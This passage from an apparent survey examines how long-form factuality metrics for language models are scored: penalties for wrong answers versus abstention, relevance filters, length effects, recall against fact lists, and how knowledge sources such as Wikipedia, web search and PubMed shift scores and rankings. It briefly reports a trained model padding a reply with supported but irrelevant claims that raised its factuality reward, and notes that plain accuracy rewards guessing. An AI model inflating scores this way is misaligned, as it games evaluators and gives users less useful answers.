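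The same conflict affects much stronger models. In the short-question test by Cheng and colleagues, o3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 64.3 percent. The researchers point out that guessing is the best strategy when models are scored on plain accuracy, and that scoring them on accuracy over attempted questions encourages hedging.

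The F-score is a compromise, and Wei and colleagues warn that it can encourage guessing. With $c$ correct answers among $a$ attempts at $N$ questions, it equals $2c/(N+a)$, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score, as with F1@K. For GPT-4o, which scored 38.4 percent in 2024, that would be any guess with a better than 19 percent chance of being right.

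Their alternative is to give one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and $-p$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects $q-p(1-q)$ points from answering. This is positive only if

$$q>\frac{p}{1+p}$$

The penalty therefore sets how confident a model should be before it answers. A penalty of 1 corresponds to 50 percent, 4 to 80 percent and 9 to 90 percent. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested would have scored above zero at $p=9$.

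*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1 on 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, although it answered 36 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 percent correctly but guessed wrongly far more often when they didn't know the answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

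What a score measures also depends on whether the model is told the scoring rules. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell each model that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, applies a penalty of 4 without telling the systems. It therefore measures how cautious the products are as sold, while AA-Omniscience also measures how well models follow an instruction to be cautious.

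No single number shows how a model trades errors against refusals. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting the abstention rate next to accuracy. It compares two models that are both 85 percent accurate, one of which abstains on 5 percent of questions and the other on 40 percent. If accuracy is measured only on attempted questions, the first model gives about 81 correct and 14 wrong answers per hundred questions, and the second gives 51 correct and 9 wrong.

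In long-form tests, the effect of refusals also depends on the formula. FActScore leaves them out of the average, while VeriScore's F1@K counts them as zero. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), abstention training lowered the open model Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore on five benchmarks from 65.63 to 30.24. The same training might have looked like an improvement under FActScore.

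### Irrelevant claims

Some models write about a related topic when they lack the requested information. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model that Amatya and colleagues had trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. Web search results supported nearly all of this reply, so the factuality part of the training reward was 0.93 out of 1. Like duplicate claims, such general statements raise the score without making the text more useful.

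A relevance filter uses a language model to decide whether each claim answers the prompt. The scorer can then delete irrelevant claims or count them as failures. Suppose two of Biography A's seven supported claims are about someone else. Without a filter, the biography scores 7/10, or 0.7. Deleting the two claims lowers the score to 5/8, or 0.63, and counting them as failures lowers it to 5/10, or 0.5.

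For each model that answered at length, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. Their filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. They warn that these drops are upper bounds. In their human audit, among claims on which both annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99 percent of those it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. If the 55 percent rate held for all the output, roughly half of the drop would come from the filter's mistakes. That rate may itself be too high, because the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure.

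Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, omit the filter and report seeing no completely irrelevant statements in their GPT-4o responses. Amatya and colleagues tested a much smaller model and also counted unrequested details as irrelevant, so the two observations don't necessarily conflict. A filter seems most useful for models that pad their answers, and scorers should report results with and without it.

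### Contradicted and unsettled claims

Song and colleagues merged contradicted and unsettled claims because contradictions were rare, and they found that models verified claims less well when they had to choose between three labels. With the two categories merged, precision on the 320 claims their annotators labelled is 176/320, or 55 percent. If the scorer leaves out unsettled claims, precision is 176/185, or 95 percent.

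Both figures can mislead. Some unsettled claims are true, and some are too vague to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a journal published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, which doesn't identify the review. Counting unsettled claims as failures may make the model look less truthful than it is. But if they don't count, a model can invent details about an obscure person without lowering its score, as long as no web page contradicts them.

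The simplest remedy is to publish all three shares. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports them for six models on three sets of prompts. Unsettled claims were the largest group for every model on every set. Contradictions were most common in biographies, probably because errors such as a wrong birth year conflict directly with the evidence.

### Averaging by response or by claim

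A scorer can calculate precision for each response and average the results, or pool the claims from all responses and calculate precision once. For Biographies A and B, the average per response is (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85, while pooling gives 11/14, or 0.79. FActScore averages by response, and so does *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for precision, recall and F1@K.

Pooling claims across responses instead of averaging precision by response reverses one comparison in the data of Amatya and colleagues. They averaged by response, but pooled precision can be calculated from their mean claim counts.

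| Biographies | Claims per response | Supported per response | Precision averaged by response | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.435 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.451 |

The base model leads by 0.013 when every response has equal weight, but FLAME leads by 0.016 when claims are pooled so that each claim has equal weight. Pooled precision is higher for both models because their longer responses tend to be more accurate and responses without claims aren't counted. It measures how reliable a randomly chosen claim is. Averaging by response is closer to what a user experiences on a randomly chosen prompt, but it gives a response with one claim as much weight as a response with fifty.

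F1@K has a similar complication, because readers can't reproduce a published score from the published precision and recall. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for each response before averaging, so the base model's reported F1@20 is 0.370, while the harmonic mean of its average precision (0.351) and average recall (0.472) is 0.403.

### Length

Precision usually falls as responses get longer, even when the same model writes them. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, changing nothing else in the prompt. Precision was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For 140 topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell less, from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

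They tested three explanations. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones. When they put a factual error into the opening sentence of each biography and let the model continue, precision in the second sentence dropped by only half a point, and precision over all later sentences was slightly higher than without the error (91.2 percent compared with 90.8). The second was that models become less accurate as the preceding text grows, but new passages were about as precise after a long text as after a short one. The evidence favoured the third, which they call facts exhaustion: a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to fill the space with less certain details. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

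A difference in precision between two models may therefore reflect the usual length of their responses more than their knowledge. A four-point drop is larger than many of the gaps between models in a ranking. Comparing models at the same requested length would remove much of this effect, though the experiment covers only GPT-4o and the numbers might differ for newer models.

F1@K penalizes short responses instead. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The version averaging 8.6 sentences per response scored 43.5 on average, and the version averaging 16.0 sentences scored 56.0. They attribute the gap to the first version's lower recall. They consider it debatable whether longer answers are always better, and note that models giving brief, direct answers lose points if competing models add background information.

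The FactGRPO training reward includes a milder penalty. It uses $S/(1+T)$ in place of $S/T$, which has the same effect as adding one failed claim to every response. Biography A would get 7/11, or 0.64, and Biography B would get 4/5, or 0.80, so B still scores higher. At a constant precision of 80 percent, the term rises from 0.67 with five claims to 0.78 with forty, so a model still gains by writing more.

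### Recall against a list of facts

Precision alone requires no *K* and no decision about what an answer should contain, and it may be enough for readers who care much more about false statements than about omissions. But a fully supported answer can leave out something essential. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but doesn't explain how she returned to it and became queen.

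Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured such omissions in Formula 1, where a complete list of relevant facts exists. Timing data show when each driver stopped, which tyres the team fitted and how much time a manoeuvre gained. Models received the data and had to explain a strategic decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Santillana measured the share of their claims that the data supported and the share of the relevant facts that they mentioned.

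In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models, at 0.89, but it covered only 46 percent of the facts and came last on F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, at 0.82, but it covered 84 percent and came first on F1. The two rankings were closer in English, where Grok 4.3 came second on precision and first on F1. When models were asked for every supportable fact, average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved.

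This is strong evidence that a text can have high precision and still leave out many of the facts, and Santillana found the same pattern in weather forecasts. The result is harder to apply to open questions, because few subjects have a complete list of facts. It is also easy to train a model to match a known list. Small models that Santillana fine-tuned on template explanations reached an F1 of about 0.98, largely by reproducing the templates.

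Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically when none exists. They object to using the median claim count as *K*, because the number of facts a question calls for can't be inferred from what models happen to write. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A search component retrieves documents about the question from Wikipedia, the web or the dataset's own references.
2. A language model extracts short facts from them, and a clustering step removes near-duplicates.
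3. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
4. A judge checks which of the facts the response states or clearly implies.

The ratings $r$ for relevance and $s$ for salience become weights, and recall is the covered share of the total weight:

$$w=\alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad R^{w}=\frac{\sum_{\text{covered}}w}{\sum_{\text{all}}w}$$

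The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between relevance and salience. Suppose a list has one central fact with weight 2 and four minor ones with weight 0.5 each. A response that covers only the central fact has an unweighted recall of 1/5, or 0.2, but a weighted recall of 2/4, or 0.5.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their figures support this for biographies and for LongForm, a set of varied writing prompts, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a recall of 42.6 percent and a precision of 38.6 percent. Models also covered a larger share of the most important facts than of the full list, which suggests that unweighted recall overstates how much important information is missing.

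The absolute numbers are less reliable. Precision on biographies was between 6 and 14 percent, and the reference lists held only about 11 facts per person. Such low precision probably reflects the documents the search found as much as it reflects the models. A fact missing from those documents can't enter the reference list either, so recall measured this way also depends on the knowledge source.

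### Weighting by importance

A flat list of facts doesn't suit a question that calls for several good examples, such as which dishes use an ingredient, because two answers with different examples can be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark built at Meta for such questions. GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and an average of 15 checks per question. Language models drafted the checks, and human annotators revised them.

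A check may require one fact, a minimum number of examples from a longer list, or steps in the right order. Chen and colleagues found that 98 percent of the questions needed more than isolated facts. Each check belongs to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. A judge decides whether the response meets the check, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. If $m$, $h$, $o$ and $c$ are the numbers of these four verdicts, the score for a tier is

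$$s=\frac{m+0.5h-2c}{m+h+o+2c}$$

A response that meets three of four checks and omits the fourth scores 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth instead, it scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. The overall score weights the answer-critical tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the context tier at 0.1, so a long list of background details can't make up for missing the main point.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, with 58.7 percent. It omitted the content of 29.2 percent of the checks and contradicted 4.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer (2.6 percent) but omitted more (38.6 percent), and came third with 53.1 percent. Even with the heavy penalty for contradictions, the differences between strong models came mostly from omissions. Part of the difficulty was recognizing the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7 percent.

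The ranking was the same with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also drafted the questions and checks. The weights and the penalty are also choices, and a medical user might want to penalize contradictions much more heavily.

GAMUT also can't replace precision, because its judge evaluates only the points on the checklist. Naming a dish outside the list of accepted examples doesn't change the score. A response could therefore meet every check and add a dozen invented details without losing a point, as long as none contradicted a check. Finding those details still requires extracting and verifying the claims in the response.

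## The choice of knowledge source

The choice of knowledge source alone can change a score, because most metrics give a true claim with no evidence in the source the same label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the source changed scores more than switching the training method did.

### A model of coverage

The following model, which does not come from any of the cited studies, separates the effect of false claims from the effect of gaps in the source. Suppose that a share $p$ of an output's claims is true. The check accepts a share $c$ of the true claims, which is the coverage, and a share $f$ of the false ones. A false claim can get through because the source contains the same error, because the evidence concerns somebody with the same name, or because the verifier misreads a passage. Out of $T$ claims, the check accepts $pcT$ true ones and $(1-p)fT$ false ones.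 Dividing by $T$ gives the measured precision:

$$P=p\,c+(1-p)\,f$$

In the running example, neither source ever supports a false claim, so $f$ is 0 and precision is simply $p$ times $c$.

| | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| True share *p* | 8/10 = 0.8 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Coverage *c*, web search | 7/8 = 0.875 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Measured precision, web search | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Coverage *c*, Wikipedia | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
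| Measured precision, Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Web search ranks B above A, but Wikipedia reverses the order. All four of B's claims are true, but three are missing from Wikipedia. F1@5 reverses too, because recall also depends on the number of supported claims. With web search, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.89. With Wikipedia, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.22.

The ranking is safe if $c$ and $f$ are the same for all models. The formula can also take the form $P=f+p(c-f)$, so the gap between two models is

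$$P_1-P_2=(p_1-p_2)(c-f)$$

The more truthful model scores higher as long as the check accepts true claims more often than false ones, but the gap between models shrinks. If the check accepts a fraction $c=0.5$ of true claims and $f=0.1$ of false ones, a real difference of 10 points appears as 4.

Equal coverage is a strong assumption. Wikipedia will support most of a model's true claims if the model sticks to birth dates and occupations, but a smaller share if it adds details from local newspapers. Obscure subjects have short articles, smaller language editions have fewer articles, and a stored copy contains nothing about events after its date. Coverage will therefore differ between models that write about poorly covered topics to different degrees. Under FActScore, refusals alone can cause such a difference, because a model that declines to describe obscure people is scored only on the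 well-covered ones.

### Wikipedia and web search

Amatya and colleagues tested the effect on their base model and the five trained models. They had already scored biography claims using web search. For 489 people with an article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, they rechecked those claims with the same verifier against passages from the person's article.

When claims were checked against the articles instead of web search, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that the articles supported. This accounts for the size of the drop, since the base model's precision with web search was 0.351 and two fifths of that is 0.14.

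With Wikipedia as the source, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the base model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The order would have stayed the same if Wikipedia had supported exactly two fifths for every model, because all the scores would have shrunk by the same factor. KnowRL remained significantly below the base model. FAITH kept the highest precision, but it makes hardly any claims.

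The models that changed rank had similar scores. With web search, FLAME was 1.3 points behind the base model and FactGRPO was 0.9 points behind. But someone who used only Wikipedia would have reported a significant gain in precision for FactGRPO that they would not have found with web search alone.

Some of the drop probably comes from the search within the articles, which matched keywords in windows of 25 words. In the human audit, annotators saw up to ten passages from each article. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 78 percent of the automatic "unsupported" verdicts and 76 percent of the "supported" ones. The Wikipedia check made mistakes in both directions, so the scores reflect those mistakes as well as Wikipedia's coverage.

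The result also looks quite different from the check by Min and colleagues, who found support elsewhere on the web for only 3 of 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support. In the newer study, the base model made an average of 27.6 claims per biography, and the web supported 12.0 of them. If Wikipedia supports two fifths of those 12.0, about 23 claims per biography lack Wikipedia support, and about 7 of these have web support. That is nearly a third, compared with a tenth in the earlier check. With a sample of only 30 claims, the true rate in the earlier check could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent, so chance explains some of the difference. The two studies also used different models and search methods.

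In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in the SAFE procedure to save money, and reported that the change of source had very little effect on the outcome. Their counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with those from SAFE, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

Both findings can hold because a correlation does not measure the level of the scores. If, in every response, Wikipedia supported exactly two fifths of the claims that Google supported, the correlation between the supported counts would be 1.0, but precision would be 60 percent lower with Wikipedia than with Google. Counts also rise with the length of a response under either source, which raises the correlation.

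The two studies also used Wikipedia differently. Huang and Chen searched the whole encyclopedia, split into 33 million passages, and allowed up to two searches per claim. They could therefore find support for a claim about a film in the film's article, even if the response was about one of its actors. Their prompts came from LongFact, which covers 38 topics and probably has fewer obscure subjects than the biography prompts.

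Amatya and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the FactAlign comparison under these conditions. On 190 LongFact prompts, the published FactAlign model beat its base model by 2.68 points of F1@100 with web search and by 3.13 points with a rebuilt index of all of Wikipedia. A model and its fine-tuned version tend to write about the same things, so their coverage should be close. Searching all of Wikipedia seems a reasonable substitute for searching the web when comparing such a pair on well-documented subjects.

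Zhao and colleagues measured which knowledge source gives verdicts closest to human verdicts. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 biography claims, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

| Procedure | Knowledge source | Agreement with annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | The subject's Wikipedia article | 69.97 |
| SAFE | Google Search, five queries per claim | 84.48 |
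| BAFE | Wikipedia article first, then one Google query if the article gives no support | 89.31 |

In one case concerning the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore failed on the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim appears in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in its article on Flaherty. FActScore, SAFE and the researchers' own procedure, BAFE, differ in more than their sources. For example, SAFE and BAFE rewrite vague references before searching the web.

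Accepting a claim when either of two sources supports it raises coverage, but it also raises the chance of accepting a false claim. If checking against Wikipedia accepted 5 percent of false claims and checking against Google accepted 10 percent, and their errors were independent, accepting support from either would accept 14.5 percent. In these biographies, the benefit of the additional coverage seems to have outweighed the harm from the additional errors.

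### Adding pages from the same source

A larger source doesn't always produce a higher score. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, asked three models to describe 1,000 each of rivers, natural disasters and car models, in English and Chinese. They split the subjects into popular, middling and rare by the number of views of their English Wikipedia pages. They scored the answers against the subject's own Wikipedia page, and again after adding the top ten results from Wikipedia's search engine. For rare subjects, they also tried adding all the pages that link to the subject's page.

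| Subjects | Evidence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular disasters, English | Own page | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| | With search results | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Rare rivers, English | Own page | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| | With search results | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| | With linking pages | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| All rivers, Chinese | Own page | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| | With search results | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

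The additional pages sometimes supplied missing evidence. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall. The search results supported this claim, but the storm's own page did not. In other cases the additional pages made verification worse, because the verifier received only the five highest-ranked paragraphs and a loosely related paragraph from another page could displace a useful one. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that poor ranking caused the large drop in Chinese. Coverage here counts only the evidence that the procedure finds, so it can fall when the source grows.

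For English disasters as a whole, adding search results raised Llama's score from 0.46 to 0.51 and lowered GPT-5's from 0.66 to 0.63. The coverage model offers an explanation. If coverage changes by $\Delta c$ and the acceptance of false claims by $\Delta f$, measured precision changes by

$$\Delta P=p\,\Delta c+(1-p)\,\Delta f$$

When the added pages lower $c$ and raise $f$, an accurate model's score falls and an inaccurate model's score rises, because the inaccurate model makes more false claims that can be accepted. Shared names could easily raise $f$. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and a search can return the wrong one. Linking pages avoid this problem because each link points to a specific river, but they didn't help GPT-5 on rare disasters or cars either.

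GPT-5 came first in every row, so the choice of evidence affected the size of its lead but not its rank. The two smaller models did change places. On popular disasters, Qwen was 2 points ahead of the other small model with one page as evidence and 3 points behind it with search results.

These figures probably overstate Wikipedia's coverage of rare subjects. Of about 426,000 rivers in Wikidata, fewer than 41,000 have an English Wikipedia page, and fewer than 18,000 have one that editors don't class as a stub (a very short, incomplete article). Braslavski and colleagues left out the stubs because they contain too little to check an answer against.

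### Other languages

Coverage varies even more between languages. For *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-4 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Native speakers checked the claims in 32 biographies per language, first against one Wikipedia page in that language and then against the internet.

| Language | Gemini Pro, one page (%) | GPT-4, one page (%) | Gemini Pro, internet (%) | GPT-4, internet (%) |
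|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.3 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | 60.9 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 90.5 |
| Bengali | 57.8 | 61.2 | 82.0 | 97.5 |

GPT-4's lead over Gemini Pro in Bengali is only 3.4 points when the knowledge source is one Wikipedia page, but 15.5 points when it is the whole internet. In Spanish and Arabic, the lead barely depends on the source. The published accuracy figures imply that the Bengali pages covered about 69 percent of Gemini Pro's true claims and 62 percent of GPT-4's. The low coverage for both models narrowed the gap, and the lower coverage for GPT-4 narrowed it further. GPT-4 appears to have made more true claims that the Bengali pages lack.

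Choosing a different Wikipedia edition makes labels more accurate in some cases. Annotators using the Spanish edition labelled claims about locally famous people more accurately than those using the English one, while the English edition worked better for little-known international figures. In Bengali, the English edition worked better for all four groups of people, including local ones. In a larger set of 100 biographies per model and language, searching a whole edition instead of one page raised scores by only 2 to 4 points.

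Vu and colleagues also ran the check automatically, with Gemini Pro as verifier, and published how many true and false claims it accepted. These figures are enough to calculate $c$ and $f$ for each source. The table shows both for Gemini Pro's biographies, which contain enough false claims for a usable estimate.

| Language | Source | Coverage *c* | False claims accepted *f* | *c* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
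| Spanish | One Wikipedia page | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| | Google Search | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | One Wikipedia page | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| | Google Search | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Bengali | One Wikipedia page | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| | Google Search | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Google Search raised coverage in every language but also made the verifier accept many more false claims. In Spanish and Arabic, the scores moved closer to the human ones, but the difference $c-f$ fell, which made real differences between models harder to see. Bengali was the only language in which Google improved both the match with human scores and the ability to tell models apart. The source that gives the most realistic score for one model therefore isn't necessarily the best for ranking several.

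In a third option, GPT-4 wrote unchecked background information about each claim, and the verifier used this alongside the Wikipedia passages. The verdicts were slightly more accurate than those based on Google in Spanish, but far less accurate in Bengali. The method is risky when the model under test also writes the evidence. In GPT-4's own Spanish biographies, 2.8 percent of claims were false, and the verifier accepted most of these (2.2 percent of all claims). It accepted a smaller share of the false claims in Arabic and Bengali, but all of these figures come from few claims.

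### Medicine and science

The evidence that specialist sources give better scores on specialist subjects is mixed. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) compared 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, with Wikipedia and Google, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. The claims came from four datasets with expert labels: SciFact and PubMedQA, which draw on research papers; HealthFC, which covers everyday health questions; and CoVert, which consists of claims from Twitter. The table gives F1 for recognizing true claims. The last row gives the score for calling every claim supported, calculated from the size of each dataset.

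| Evidence | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Google snippets | 82.7 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Evidence supplied with the dataset | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| None, every claim labelled supported | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed works better for specialized claims and Wikipedia for everyday ones. This is plausible, but the last row weakens the evidence for it. Only Wikipedia on HealthFC scored higher than accepting every claim would have, and only by 0.1. In that test, the system accepted 93 percent of the true claims but also about 80 percent of the false ones, so $c-f$ was only 0.13. The verifier was a small language-inference model that had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", and a better one might show a clearer difference between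 the sources.

Google beat the rule on the two research datasets, but Vladika and Matthes regard this as an artefact. A Google snippet is short and often contains a website's verdict on the claim instead of evidence. On PubMedQA, the snippets produced a higher score than the dataset's own evidence.

These datasets contain short claims that people selected for checking. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, scored long medical answers instead. They took doctors' replies to 300 questions on Reddit and had a language model add explanations and sympathetic remarks without changing the advice. They checked the claims against three sources: a language model's own knowledge, the original doctor's reply, and a collection of medical abstracts, reference articles and textbooks. The score varied considerably with the source, as one would expect, because the three checks measure different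 things. A correct explanation that the language model added has no support in the doctor's reply, so checking against that reply is closer to measuring faithfulness than factuality.

The medical collection originally included Wikipedia, but the researchers removed it because searches for medical claims occasionally returned plots of films and television series. Such passages can raise $f$ if the verifier mistakes a fictional treatment for a real one.

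The follow-up study *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's fact-checking with clinicians' judgments. The clinicians had marked the errors in answers about mental health and prenatal care. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked the claims in these answers against 30.3 million medical passages and labeled each claim supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous. The table covers a subset of answers that five clinicians had checked a second time.

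| Labels that count as an error | Share of clinicians' errors found (%) | Share of flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 55.8 | 47.1 |

Counting unsupported claims as errors more than doubled the share of real errors found, but it still missed 44 percent of them, and about half of the flags were false alarms. On the full set of 540 answers, F1 for finding errors was below 9 percent under all three rules.

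The corpus worked better for claims that researchers had written from the scientific literature. It contained 81 to 90 percent of the passages that settle the claims in SciFact and a larger version of it, and F1 on these datasets was about 70 percent when only refuted claims counted as errors. F1 was 39 and 50 percent on two datasets of COVID-19 and other health claims, whose evidence came from news articles and other web pages. Huang and colleagues attribute these lower scores to missing evidence, which is probably part of the reason. The labelling rule also matters. F1 on CovidFact, one of these two datasets, rose from 50 to 78 percent when "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted as errors.

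They also tried Google Scholar and a Google search limited to authoritative domains, such as government and university sites, but report that these didn't resolve the failures. Some claims have no evidence anywhere because the model invented them, and for those a bigger corpus only adds passages on related topics.

### Errors and conflicts in the source

Sources also contain mistakes. In September 2025, Braslavski and colleagues found the Chicago River listed as 156 miles long in Wikipedia and 1.6 miles long in Wikidata. The Wikidata figure was wrong, so a model that gave the correct length would fail a check against it. Such errors lower $c$, because the source contradicts true claims, and raise $f$ when a model makes the same mistake as the source. Shared mistakes may be common with Wikipedia, since language models train on it and can learn its errors.

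In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked Wikipedia itself claim by claim. They split 1,485 articles about people, including everyone in the original FActScore prompts, into claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged that the cited sources did not support 26.5 percent of the claims in the main text, so Wikipedia's factual precision by this standard is 73.5 percent.

This doesn't mean that a quarter of Wikipedia is false, because the study covered only sentences that cite a source freely available online, and many articles rely on books and paywalled journalism. A sentence may also cite one source while its details come from another cited elsewhere in the paragraph. In the articles' introductions, 19.3 percent of claims had no support in the rest of the article, often because birth and death dates appeared only at the top. A scorer who uses Wikipedia as the reference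 trusts a good deal of material that would be hard to verify with the same method.

Evidence on how quickly Wikipedia's editors catch mistakes is old. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information*, a 2015 review, describes a 2008 experiment that planted false statements in well-maintained articles. According to the review, editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. A copy of Wikipedia made while the rest remained would have preserved them.

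Web search has wider coverage but less quality control. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) compares web search with the references cited in Wikipedia articles. Search was faster and found more documents, but the documents varied in credibility. There were fewer references, but Wikipedia's editors had vetted them, and they were less likely to concern a different person with the same name. Search results also change over time, which makes scores hard to reproduce. *VeriFact* (2025) addresses this by publishing the full web pages with its benchmark so everyone can use the same evidence, although any errors in those pages then stay in the benchmark.

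The scorer needs a rule for passages that disagree. The verifier in the study of rivers, disasters and cars accepts a claim if at least one paragraph supports it, which raises both $c$ and $f$. When annotators audited VeriScore's verdicts for Amatya and colleagues, they had to choose "cannot tell" if the evidence conflicted. The researchers counted this answer as unsupported, which lowers both $c$ and $f$. Huang and colleagues gave conflicts their own label, "ambiguous", which the verifier used for 3.7 to 6.6 percent of claims, depending on the search method.

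None of these rules accounts for the strength of the evidence. Vladika and Matthes give the example of the claim that ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus. Their system found a 1998 paper in PubMed describing ginkgo as a treatment for tinnitus and labeled the claim supported. In Wikipedia, it found a summary of systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. The reviews had found no evidence of a benefit, so the system labeled the claim refuted. The experts agreed with the second label. PubMed is the more specialized source, but it contains decades of individual studies alongside the reviews that later overturned them. A scorer who uses it needs a way to give the reviews more weight.

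## Finding and judging the evidence

Even with a suitable knowledge source, a scorer can reach the wrong verdict, because it reads only the few passages its search returns and may misread those. For example, Wikipedia supports the claim "Samuel Oboh is an architect", but a scorer goes through four steps to confirm it, and an error at any of them can change the score.

1. The scorer turns the claim into a query. VeriScore simply searches for the claim itself. Min and colleagues also tried turning claims into questions and comparing the answers with the expected ones. For "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" the answer came back as "Vice President". That was also correct, but it didn't match "architect", so the procedure rejected a supported claim. Poor queries usually lower the score.
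2. The search component ranks the results. If the right page ranks too low, the verifier never reads it, which lowers the score. A page about somebody with the same name can raise it.
3. The scorer selects passages from the pages. Leaving out the sentence with the evidence lowers the score, while leaving out a qualification or correction can make a false claim look supported.
4. The verifier gives a verdict. Several of the verifiers that Min and colleagues tested accepted the unsupported claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. Such assumptions raise the score. A verifier that insists on matching wording lowers it.

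Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from ChatGPT, which was given five passages per claim. In 21 cases none of the passages contained direct evidence, and in 5 an irrelevant passage misled the model. In only one case did it have the right passage and still misjudge it. Three search methods gave almost the same accuracy, so better ranking alone would probably not have helped much.

Missing evidence doesn't always lower the score. When ChatGPT was the verifier, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported, so it probably often filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions.

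### Search results, snippets and full pages

Three annotators judged 320 claims for Song and colleagues, looking first at each search result separately and then at all the results together. They found 135 claims inconclusive, 128 because the results didn't settle some part of the claim and 7 because some results supported the claim and others contradicted it. All three annotators judged the same 50 claims and agreed on 82 percent of them, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain why so many claims were inconclusive.

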